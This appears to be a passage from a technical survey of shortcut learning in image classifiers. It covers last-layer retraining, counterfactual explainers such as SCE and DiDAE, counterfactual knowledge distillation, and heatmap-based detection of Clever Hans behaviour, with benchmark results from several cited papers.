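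Puli and colleagues object that an early preference for simple features does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show mathematically how this failure can happen in a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d values, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share q of examples.

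The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from the start, while those on the core feature start far behind. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large logit margin m, those examples have little influence on training, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). At m = 5, an example has about 1% of the influence it had at m = 0. The core feature's weights then almost stop growing. If q shrinks faster than 1/ln d, then as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

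LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations and did a simplified calculation for one neuron, both with a fixed fraction q of exceptions. In the calculation, the shortcut's margin settles at ln((1 − q)/q), and the core feature then grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) times that margin. This is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature eventually catches up but takes much longer when exceptions are rare. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned the core feature while others kept the shortcut.

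The details of training also affect how strongly a network relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and the digits later. Smaller training batches reduced the bias towards colour. Adding random noise to the images increased it, as the memorisation account would predict, since noise gives a network more ways to fit the exceptions.

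### Learning what each class looks like

Ordinary classifiers can stop learning once some feature predicts the label. A generative classifier learns a model of the inputs in each class, p(x | y), and predicts the class under which the input is most probable, weighted by how common each class is. It has to model the core feature as well as the shortcut, because both are part of the input.

Suppose the core feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, and the shortcut is 3 or −3, with the wrong sign in 5% of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method, weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The core feature gets a weight of 2/0.01 = 200, and the shortcut gets 5.4/1.71, or about 3.2. The exceptions are rare, but they make the shortcut vary within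 each class, which lowers its weight and can move the boundary.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared modern generative models with ordinary classifiers. The generative models had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (79.4% against 32.2%), CelebA (69.4% against 50.5%) and CivilComments (61.4% against 53.3%). On CivilComments, however, they were less accurate on ordinary test data (79.8% against 90.6%).

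The Waterbirds gap between generative and ordinary image classifiers is probably larger than most users would see, because all the models started from random weights. Ordinary classifiers that start from a network trained on ImageNet reach 70–75% on the worst group. The two kinds of classifier also had different architectures, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

### Moving the boundary without changing the features

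If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, changing only the classifier head should fix the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the usual way, froze the encoder, and replaced the head with a new linear one fitted on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. The features stay the same, so only the boundary's position in feature space can change.

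| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is to rely on negation words. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the classifier stops using a shortcut that usually works.

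These results match or come close to those of group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst and needs group labels for every training example. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that most of group DRO's advantage also comes from better weights in the last layer rather than from better core features.

The core feature was therefore already encoded, but the original head made too little use of it. The clearest example is a Waterbirds network whose training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but rose to 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That is close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Some of the network's ability to recognize birds probably came from earlier training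 on ImageNet.

The new head works best on examples that the encoder has not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused the training data. Memorisation may explain this. In the three-feature example, refitting the head on the same exception would give the noise feature the same weight. The method also requires people to label the groups in the held-out data, so they must already know what the shortcut is.

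### When a new head is not enough

A new head cannot restore a feature that the encoder failed to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, which was the core feature. When the digit always matched the label in training, every network had 0% accuracy on the worst group with its original head. A new head recovered high accuracy when the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of training images, a new head recovered the core feature well even for the photographs.

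This helps reconcile the results with those of Shah and colleagues, who used the same kind of car and truck images with a perfect shortcut. Scrambling showed that their networks didn't use the photographs, but it couldn't show whether the features still encoded them.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training learns the core feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. It also reports that a new head has more difficulty amplifying a core feature that is weakly present. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the benefit of retraining to lower weights on the neurons that encode the shortcut. When the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, those neurons still encoded it after long training.

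Moving the boundary may also achieve only part of what retraining the whole network can. When texture and shape conflict, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, and follow shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new head on images with altered textures raised the share that followed shape to 34.0%, whereas training an entire network on those images gave 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to test all four combinations of diagnosis and patch.

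| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new head detected more cancers but misclassified more benign lesions without patches as cancer, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A new head can lower such a neuron's weight, but it cannot separate the two signals unless other neurons cancel out the patch.

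With the new head, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one in both classes, which would be odd if it had stopped using patches. In both the retraining and test data, the patches on malignant images were pasted and those on benign images were real. The new head may therefore have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be another shortcut.

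## Finding shortcuts by changing an input until the decision flips

Retraining the classifier head can move the boundary away from a shortcut, but only if people already know what the shortcut is. Counterfactuals can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified. A counterfactual is a realistic altered version of an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. If changing only one property flips the decision, the decision on that input depended on that property.

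Someone still has to judge whether the property should matter. Suppose a classifier is meant to recognise smiling faces, and most of the training images of smiling faces have a copyright tag in the corner. A counterfactual might remove the smile, or keep the smile and remove the tag. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit a true counterfactual if it changes the intended feature, and a false counterfactual if it flips the decision without changing that feature. A false counterfactual is still a correct finding about the classifier, because it exposes a shortcut.

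Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision, are less suited to finding some shortcuts. Bender and colleagues point out that heatmaps can miss a dependence on an object's size or on the colours of the whole image, and cannot mark something that is absent from the image.

### Why the search needs a generator

The simplest search would look for the nearest image in another class. For most photographs, that image is an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original and tells a person nothing. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, therefore write the usual search with an extra condition. If the classifier's score f is positive for the original image x, the search looks for an altered image x′ that solves

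minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ on the data manifold,

where d is a distance between images. Nobody has a formula for the data manifold, so researchers approximate it with a generator, a network trained to produce images like those in a dataset.

They tested how much the generator matters in their own method, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), using pictures of a small square against a plain background. The brightness of the square determines the label, and the brightness of the background is a shortcut. To detect adversarial edits, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start, and counted how often the edits that flipped the classifier's decision also flipped the imitation's. This happened for 96.1% of the edits with the generator and 41.4% without it. Removing the generator also meant that the search flipped only 48.5% of the images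 instead of all of them.

But two networks can also agree on an edit that isn't meaningful, because many adversarial perturbations change fragile features that separately trained networks share.

Even a realistic shortest step can be hard to interpret. In the example of the horse and the tag, the shortest step to "car" weakened both the horse shape and the tag, so a viewer comparing the images could not tell which change mattered. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer an edit that clearly changes one feature, even if it is longer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual. Several different counterfactuals for each image are also useful, because a classifier can use the intended feature and a shortcut together, and a single edit may show only one.

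### How the main methods steer an edit

Many recent methods use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images and can gradually turn pure noise into a picture. Guided diffusion adds some noise to a photograph, then uses the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards another class. DiME and its faster version FastDiME work this way. A related method, ACE, passes the image through the diffusion model again at every step, and at the end restores the original pixels in parts that did not need to change.

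SCE builds on ACE. It follows the gradient of a smoother imitation of the classifier, so small irregularities in the boundary are less likely to trap the search. It restores original pixels at every step, which keeps the edits sparse. After it finds one counterfactual, it blocks those changes, so the next one has to be different. For a classifier of blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed whether the face looked male or female, which showed that the classifier was using gender as a shortcut.

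The table compares the methods on a classifier of smiling faces, trained on photographs in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling.

| Method | Images flipped | Share of flips that also flipped the second network |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% |

However, ACE did better than SCE on ordinary photographs without tags. ACE flipped 99.0% of the images, compared with 81.0% for SCE. The second network agreed on 98.0% of ACE's flips and 92.6% of SCE's.

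*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier's own features instead. Its method, Mirror-CFE, uses Tanay and Griffin's reflection across the boundary, but applies it to feature vectors. It follows the straight path from the original vector to its mirror image and crosses the boundary halfway along. A trained decoder turns points on the path into pictures, so a user can watch the image change as the decision flips.

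Just past the boundary, the change was sometimes still invisible. Chowdhury and colleagues describe two of their three clothing examples and their blood-cell example as adversarial at that stage, and the changes became visible only closer to the mirror image. They also blurred the pictures, which should destroy faint adversarial changes, but 99% of the pictures just past the boundary stayed in their new class after blurring on both datasets. The blur test may therefore miss some adversarial edits. Because the path follows the boundary normal, it can also mix several concepts, as the shortest step did for the horse and the tag.

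Earlier methods connected a classifier's features to pictures or to named concepts. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) fitted a linear map from a classifier's last features to the input of an existing image generator, so they could picture changes in those features without training a new generator. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* used a library of 168 concept vectors and never added more of a concept than the training examples contained. It produced a score for each concept rather than a picture.

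### Repairing a classifier with its own mistakes

A false counterfactual can also serve as a training example. Bender, Delzer and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person, whether it changed the intended feature.
3. If it did not, add the altered image to the training data with the original image's label.
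4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

The two-feature example from the previous section shows why this should work. Changing the shortcut of the training example (1, 3) from 3 to −3 flips the decision, although the core feature stays the same. The teacher therefore adds (1, −3) to the training data with label 1, the exception that removed all the weight from the shortcut. A generator can supply hundreds of such exceptions, which makes them harder to memorise than a few natural ones.

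Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. They report average group accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies for each combination of class and shortcut. The table compares CFKD with Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining and with RR-ClArC, which estimates the direction of a labelled artefact in feature space and penalises the classifier's sensitivity to changes in that direction.

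| Dataset | Shortcut | Original | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

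CFKD had the highest accuracy on four of the datasets, even though only the other two methods received correct group labels. The first four tests used only 1,000 images and a very strong shortcut, which is hard for last-layer retraining because there are few exceptions to learn from.

The follicle dataset has a naturally occurring shortcut. It contains 1,507 images from rat ovaries, and the task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size alone gives the right answer for about 82% of the images. The counterfactual that Bender and colleagues show changed the follicle's size before the repair and the cells inside it afterward.

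In one test on the square pictures, the classifier fell to chance when the teacher answered at random, so the benefit depended on the teacher's judgement and not only on the extra images. A human teacher improved the classifier in that test, but in most experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. Anyone with such a network could use it instead of the faulty classifier, so these results show what good feedback can achieve rather than what a typical user would get.

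The quality of the counterfactuals mattered just as much. All the CFKD results in the table used SCE. With ACE, CFKD still reached 79.4% accuracy on the smiling faces, but it didn't change the accuracy on the square pictures or the tissue images. DiME and FastDiME lowered the tissue classifier's accuracy from 55.3% to 48.4% and 50.8%, respectively.

### DiDAE, which changes one dictionary atom at a time

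SCE has to compute gradients through a diffusion model for every image, which is slow, and it separates features most easily when they occupy different parts of the picture. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a faster method called DiDAE, short for disentangled diffusion autoencoder. It makes each edit along one atom of a dictionary and can rank thousands of atoms by how often they change a classifier's decision:

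1. A frozen encoder, such as CLIP, turns each image into a feature vector. The classifier under study may use a different encoder.
2. A dictionary, usually from a sparse autoencoder, supplies the atoms. For image i, the list aᵢ records how far the features extend along each atom's direction.
3. A sparse regression predicts the real classifier's logit margin yᵢ from aᵢ. It chooses a list of weights β and a constant b to minimise (1/N) Σ(β·aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Σ|βₖ|, where N is the number of images. The last term sets most weights to exactly zero. The atoms that keep a weight become candidates, and the fitted formula becomes a linear stand-in for the classifier.
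4. For each image and candidate, DiDAE moves the atom's strength to the lowest or highest value observed in a validation set, whichever end brings the stand-in closer to its boundary. If the step-to-boundary formula shows that this step is too short to cross, DiDAE drops the edit.
5. A diffusion decoder turns the edited features into a picture. It reuses the noise that reproduces the original photograph, which helps to preserve the pose, layout and texture.
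6. The real classifier labels the picture, and the encoder measures the atom's strength again. The edit counts as a confirmed flip if the decision changed and the atom moved in the intended direction.

The regression in step 3 finds only correlations, so it may select an atom the classifier ignores if that atom often appears with one the classifier uses. The final step can catch this mistake because it tests the picture on the real classifier. Because the regression is sparse, it may also drop an atom the classifier uses when another atom carries nearly the same information. DiDAE never tests dropped atoms, so this mistake is harder to catch.

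### Rail tracks in pictures of freight cars

Bender and colleagues tried the ranking on a linear head that separates freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3 features. They trained the head on ImageNet photographs without planting a shortcut. For the dictionary, they used a public one for CLIP with 6,144 atoms.

A common way to explore a dictionary is to look at its most active atoms. On these photographs, the most active atom responds to trains. Both classes are train cars, so that atom doesn't help explain how the classifier tells them apart.

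The ranking gave a different list. Only four atoms had any confirmed flips. The top one was automatically named "bin", but its edits changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. Rail tracks came second, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti came third. An earlier study had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

The pictures also showed that the name "tracks" was too broad. The atom represents a central view down a track that recedes into the distance, often with no car in sight, rather than rails anywhere in the image. The classifier labels such an empty track "freight car".

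Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the track edits often rebuild the whole scene instead of just adding rails. If an edit also removes the passenger car, the decision may flip partly because the car is gone, so the evidence for a shortcut is somewhat weaker than the count suggests. The classifier's label for an empty track shows that it associates tracks with freight cars, but not how much the tracks matter when a car is clearly visible.

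One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the error. But the groups were very small. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks, so the shortcut did little harm on these test photographs. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 percentage points, about as much as the whole repair did, so the result is weak evidence that the repair works.

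### Rankings where the shortcut was known

A planted shortcut gives a clearer test. In ImageNet, fireboats often appear with a jet of water, and lifeboats do not. A classifier trained on all the photographs was already at least 99.6% accurate, so Bender and colleagues made the jet more important by keeping a fireboat in the training data only if the dictionary's water-jet atom was active, and a lifeboat only if it was inactive.

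The water-jet atom ranked first. The linear stand-in predicted 444 flips for it. After decoding, 109 pictures flipped the real classifier, and in 92 of them the atom had moved as intended. An atom named "hertfordshire" had the second-most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were confirmed, so a researcher without the decoded pictures would have ranked it far too high.

This test was easier than searching for an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had used the same atom to plant the jet. The dictionary was therefore certain to contain an atom for it.

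They also ranked the atoms for two other classifiers. In one test, each picture showed several three-digit numbers, the classifier had to detect 128, and 713 was the planted shortcut. The atoms for those two numbers were the top two of about 1,000, and no other atom had a confirmed flip. But the researchers had trained the encoder to recognise every number, which made the atoms unusually easy to separate.

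In the other test, the classifier had to tell crocodiles from lizards, and the surroundings were the shortcut. Adjusting one atom was often not enough to cross the boundary, so DiDAE weakened one atom and strengthened another in the same edit. Two atom pairs that changed the animal ranked above three that changed the surroundings. In one example, the edit replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged.

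| Classifier | Group accuracy before repair | Group accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Number 128, with 713 as the shortcut | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | 57% | 64% |
| Freight car or passenger car | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5% | 98.1% |

After the repair, the fireboat classifier's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, as expected if the repair reduced its use of the jet. The crocodile classifier still performed poorly, so identifying a shortcut does not guarantee that the repair will remove most of the errors.

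### Speed and quality compared with slower methods

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE and SCE more broadly on three classifiers with strong planted shortcuts. They give most weight to the share of the classifier's group error that one round of CFKD removes. They measure this on real or synthetic test images rather than on the counterfactuals, so an invisible adversarial edit should not raise a method's score.

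| Measure | Method | Square | Blond hair | Tumours in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group error removed | DiDAE | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| Group error removed | SCE | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| Images with a flip that also flipped a second network | DiDAE | 81.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% |
| Images with a flip that also flipped a second network | SCE | 92.1% | 96.5% | 43.0% |
| Counterfactuals per second | DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
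| Counterfactuals per second | SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DiDAE was about 17 times as fast as SCE on tissue images and about 2,400 times as fast on images of squares. SCE still repaired the square classifier better. The square and its background occupy separate areas, which suits SCE's approach of restoring pixels region by region.

DiDAE's lead on blond hair is less impressive than it looks, because its dictionary for that test had only two directions, which the researchers had fitted to human labels for blond hair and gender. This gave DiDAE the shortcut in advance, whereas SCE had to find it. The tissue comparison is fairer because DiDAE used a dictionary learned without labels, but its result varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, and SCE had only one run.

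SCE flipped many more of the blond-hair decisions, but in the random samples it often did so by painting masks or odd textures on the faces. DiDAE's edits usually changed the hair or the gender naturally, but many failed to flip the decision. The classifier used both properties about equally, so when an edit changed one, the other still supported the original class. A failed flip therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the edited feature, since it may use that feature together with another that the edit left unchanged.

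Bender and colleagues also tried deleting the shortcut's direction from frozen features and retraining the head, much like the removal methods discussed earlier. Deletion removed 53.4% of the error on the square pictures and 22.6% on blond hair, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% for CFKD on the same kind of classifier. Bender and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores the concept along several redundant directions, so the head can still use the concept after one direction is deleted.

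### Flips without real data nearby

An edit can cross the boundary and end where there are no real examples. Gemou and colleagues call a change of prediction a supported flip if it ends close enough to real examples of the new class in feature space, and an unsupported flip otherwise. Their search can also find no flip within its fixed radius.

The share of supported flips closely followed the share of all flips across their datasets. They take this to mean that useful counterfactuals depend on reaching regions with real data. It could also mean that their test for support rejected few flips and so added little information. Searches on chest X-rays failed more often than searches on the other data and produced fewer supported flips. In one case on handwritten digits, a failed search succeeded after they added a term that pulled it towards real examples of the target class. The term also reduced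 the distance from the endpoint to the nearest such example from 11.32 to 6.06.

The number of flips is also a poor way to compare classifiers. The two digit classifiers described at the start differed by 65 points in success rate but only 0.01 in accuracy, and the gap can be large even between heads that use identical features. With one pair of image and text encoders, applied to film posters and plot summaries, retraining only the head changed the success rate by up to 59 points and the accuracy by up to 2. If a search finds fewer flips along a shortcut in one classifier than in another, the first one's boundary may simply be farther from the data in every direction.

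Requiring real data nearby can also hide a shortcut. In the earlier collection, every horse has s = 2 and t = 1, every car has s = 0 and t = 0, and the classifier uses only the tag t. Removing the tag from a horse gives (2, 0), which the classifier labels "car". The nearest real car is 2 units away, so a strict test would reject this edit as unsupported, even though it exposes the shortcut. Changing both properties would produce a typical car at (0, 0), but would not show which property the classifier used.

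DiDAE limits each atom to the range found in real data but does not restrict how atoms are combined. It therefore allows the informative edit to (2, 0), as well as combinations that no photograph could contain. Whether such an edit is realistic depends largely on the decoder.

### Changes that the generator adds

A generator can carry correlations from its own training data into an edit. For example, if most blond people in its training photographs wear makeup, an edit meant to lighten someone's hair may add makeup too. Either change could then have flipped the decision. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies such correlations as a common cause of unintended changes and proposes a method meant to keep irrelevant properties fixed while it steers the image across the boundary.

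DiDAE's check confirms only that the intended atom moved, so it does not solve this problem. Other atoms may have moved too, as they probably did in the rebuilt railway scenes. A stricter check would measure every candidate atom before and after the edit, and count the flip only if all but the intended one stayed nearly the same.

Counterfactuals can also be made without using the classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) compare two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, separate the factors the sets share from those particular to each, and swap only the particular ones. They argue that edits designed to cross a classifier's boundary inherit its shortcuts and other faults. This is a disadvantage when studying how a disease changes an image, but an audit of the classifier needs edits that reveal those faults. A method that doesn't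 use the classifier can show how the classes differ in the data, but not which differences the classifier relies on. If all the patients' scans came from one hospital, the method could also swap that hospital's style.

### Missing atoms and disputed labels

DiDAE can find a shortcut only if the dictionary has an atom for it and the decoder can draw it. In the freight-car test, the classifier used DINOv3 features while the dictionary described CLIP features, so a property encoded only by DINOv3 could not have appeared in the ranking. A short list of atoms therefore does not rule out other shortcuts. The atoms can also mix concepts. On the square pictures, a dictionary built from the directions of greatest variance found the two brightness levels but blended the horizontal and vertical positions.

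A person, or a model standing in for one, also has to decide which atoms are spurious. DiDAE reduces this work because a teacher can label a whole direction from a few pairs of pictures instead of judging every counterfactual. On the square pictures, this worked as well as separate judgements. On blond hair, it removed 20.9% of the error, compared with 32.7% for separate judgements, because the directions were less cleanly separated and one label had to cover every edit along a direction.

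The DiDAE paper's first author labelled the directions for the ImageNet rankings, so those results do not show whether other people would agree with the labels. Some people would have reason to disagree, because graffiti may be useful evidence for sorting photographs from the same railway but would be a shortcut if the classifier had to recognise newly painted freight cars.

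## Tests of shortcut detection where the answer is known

It is hard to judge whether a method has found a real shortcut when nobody knows what the classifier uses. Researchers therefore test detection methods on classifiers with a planted shortcut, or on data with a natural shortcut that can be identified from records, such as which hospital each image came from. These tests can count false alarms as well as correct detections. Researchers can also use them to compare methods that edit inputs to cross the decision boundary with methods that don't search for the boundary, such as heatmaps.

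### Heatmap clusters and the horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse photographs without anyone having planted it as a test. They compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, which contained a source tag found on about a fifth of the horse photographs.

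Reading thousands of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) links similar heatmaps and looks for clusters among them. For the Fisher vector model's horse images, it found four clusters: a horse with a rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other surroundings of horse riding.

A cluster suggests a shortcut but does not confirm it. In the invented three-class example, the image with s = 2 and t = 1 has a horse logit of 7, with 4 from the shape and 3 from the tag. A heatmap would mark the tag strongly, yet the prediction stays "horse" when the tag is removed. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's horse score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from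 "car" to "horse". This edit crosses the boundary by changing one property, so it confirms that the model relies on the tag for that photograph and that pair of classes. The hurdle cluster alone does not show whether removing the hurdles would change any prediction.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through its heatmaps. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network treated it as evidence for the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The study could not measure how many shortcuts SpRAy missed or how often it raised a false alarm, because nobody had a list of the true shortcuts.

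### Shortcuts inherited from an encoder

Many classifiers add a new head to an encoder that somebody else trained without class labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in such encoders. An encoder has no class score to explain, so they explained the similarity between two images. They used BiLRP, which divides the dot product of the two images' feature vectors among pairs of regions, one from each image.

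One test used chest X-rays in which all the COVID-19 images came from a public collection on GitHub, while most of the negative images came from an older archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A classifier built on the medical encoder PubMedCLIP had a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly labeled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as COVID-19. BiLRP showed that the encoder treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had text printed on them.

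The encoder only partly explains the high false positive rate. About 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH archive and none of the positive ones did, so signs of an image's source also helped separate the two classes when the new head was trained.

A test on eight kinds of truck better isolates the encoder's effect. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched images of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues then pasted a logo onto every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP's features but by at most 0.6 points with three other encoders, so CLIP's drop was not simply due to the logo hiding the trucks. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%.

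In images of 16 kinds of fish, the encoders SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people holding the fish and hardly to the fish themselves. When only images with people remained and the classes were rebalanced, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins, compared with 2.0 for a network trained with labels. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the encoders' reliance on people to the training method, which rewards matching two crops of the same picture. A person in the centre is usually enough to match them. Any classifier built on such an encoder can have the same problem, and training a new head can't recover details of the fish that the encoder has suppressed.

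Similar faults occur in anomaly detectors, which learn from images of intact products and flag images that differ too much from them. One simple detector gave weight to fine pixel noise across the whole picture. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out this noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image first almost eliminated the loss in performance.

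Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) had earlier used a different measure in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*. Their images came with outlines of the true defects, and they subtracted the overlap between heatmap and outline from the detection accuracy. For toothbrushes, one detector scored 96.4 for detection and only about 20 for overlap. However, an inaccurate heatmap can also raise this score, so the score cannot separate real shortcuts from false alarms. The image-shrinking test avoids this problem because it changes the input and counts the errors.

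### Nine datasets with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested detection and repair together in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). They used the five datasets from the CFKD experiments in the previous section, four of them in two versions. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the one-sided version, it is balanced in one class and split 98 to 2 in the other. Each version has 800 training images, with eight in each rare group. The fifth dataset, the ovarian follicles, keeps its natural shortcut.

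The researchers knew the shortcut and the group of every image. They tried five repairs, four of which need group labels. They ran those four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy clusters. The table gives average group accuracy for three of the repairs on the datasets where SpRAy produced usable labels.

| Dataset | Original | Last-layer retraining, true labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD, no labels |
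|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two-sided | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Square, one-sided | 68.1% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling faces, two-sided | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tumours in tissue, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine datasets when the other methods received true labels. This is weaker support than an independent reproduction would give, because Bender helped to create CFKD and the teacher was again a network trained on balanced data. On all five datasets that appear in both papers, CFKD's accuracy matches the earlier figure to the decimal, so these are probably the same runs. The results for last-layer retraining did change, and CFKD's lead over it on the follicles fell from 10.6 points in the earlier paper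 to 1.2 here.

SpRAy was much less reliable here than in the horse study. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task, where gender is the shortcut. On the two-sided smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold copyright tag, but only six belonged there, and it missed the group's other four images. It worked almost perfectly on the square pictures.

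Even that success relied heavily on human judgment. Automatic clustering rarely gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on a map of the heatmaps. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have got the same result.

### What a successful or failed repair shows

The square pictures allow an unusually direct check because only two features matter, the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background. Delzer and Bender generated pictures for a grid of brightness values and plotted the classifier's decisions. In the two-sided version, the boundary ran almost parallel to the axis for the square's brightness, so the square had almost no effect on the classifier's decisions. The classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

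Last-layer retraining barely improved this classifier, even with the true labels, because the classifier had already memorised the 32 images used for retraining. It classified them all correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly moved. Delzer and Bender had no unseen images to spare for the retraining. The failed repair therefore does not show that the background did not matter.

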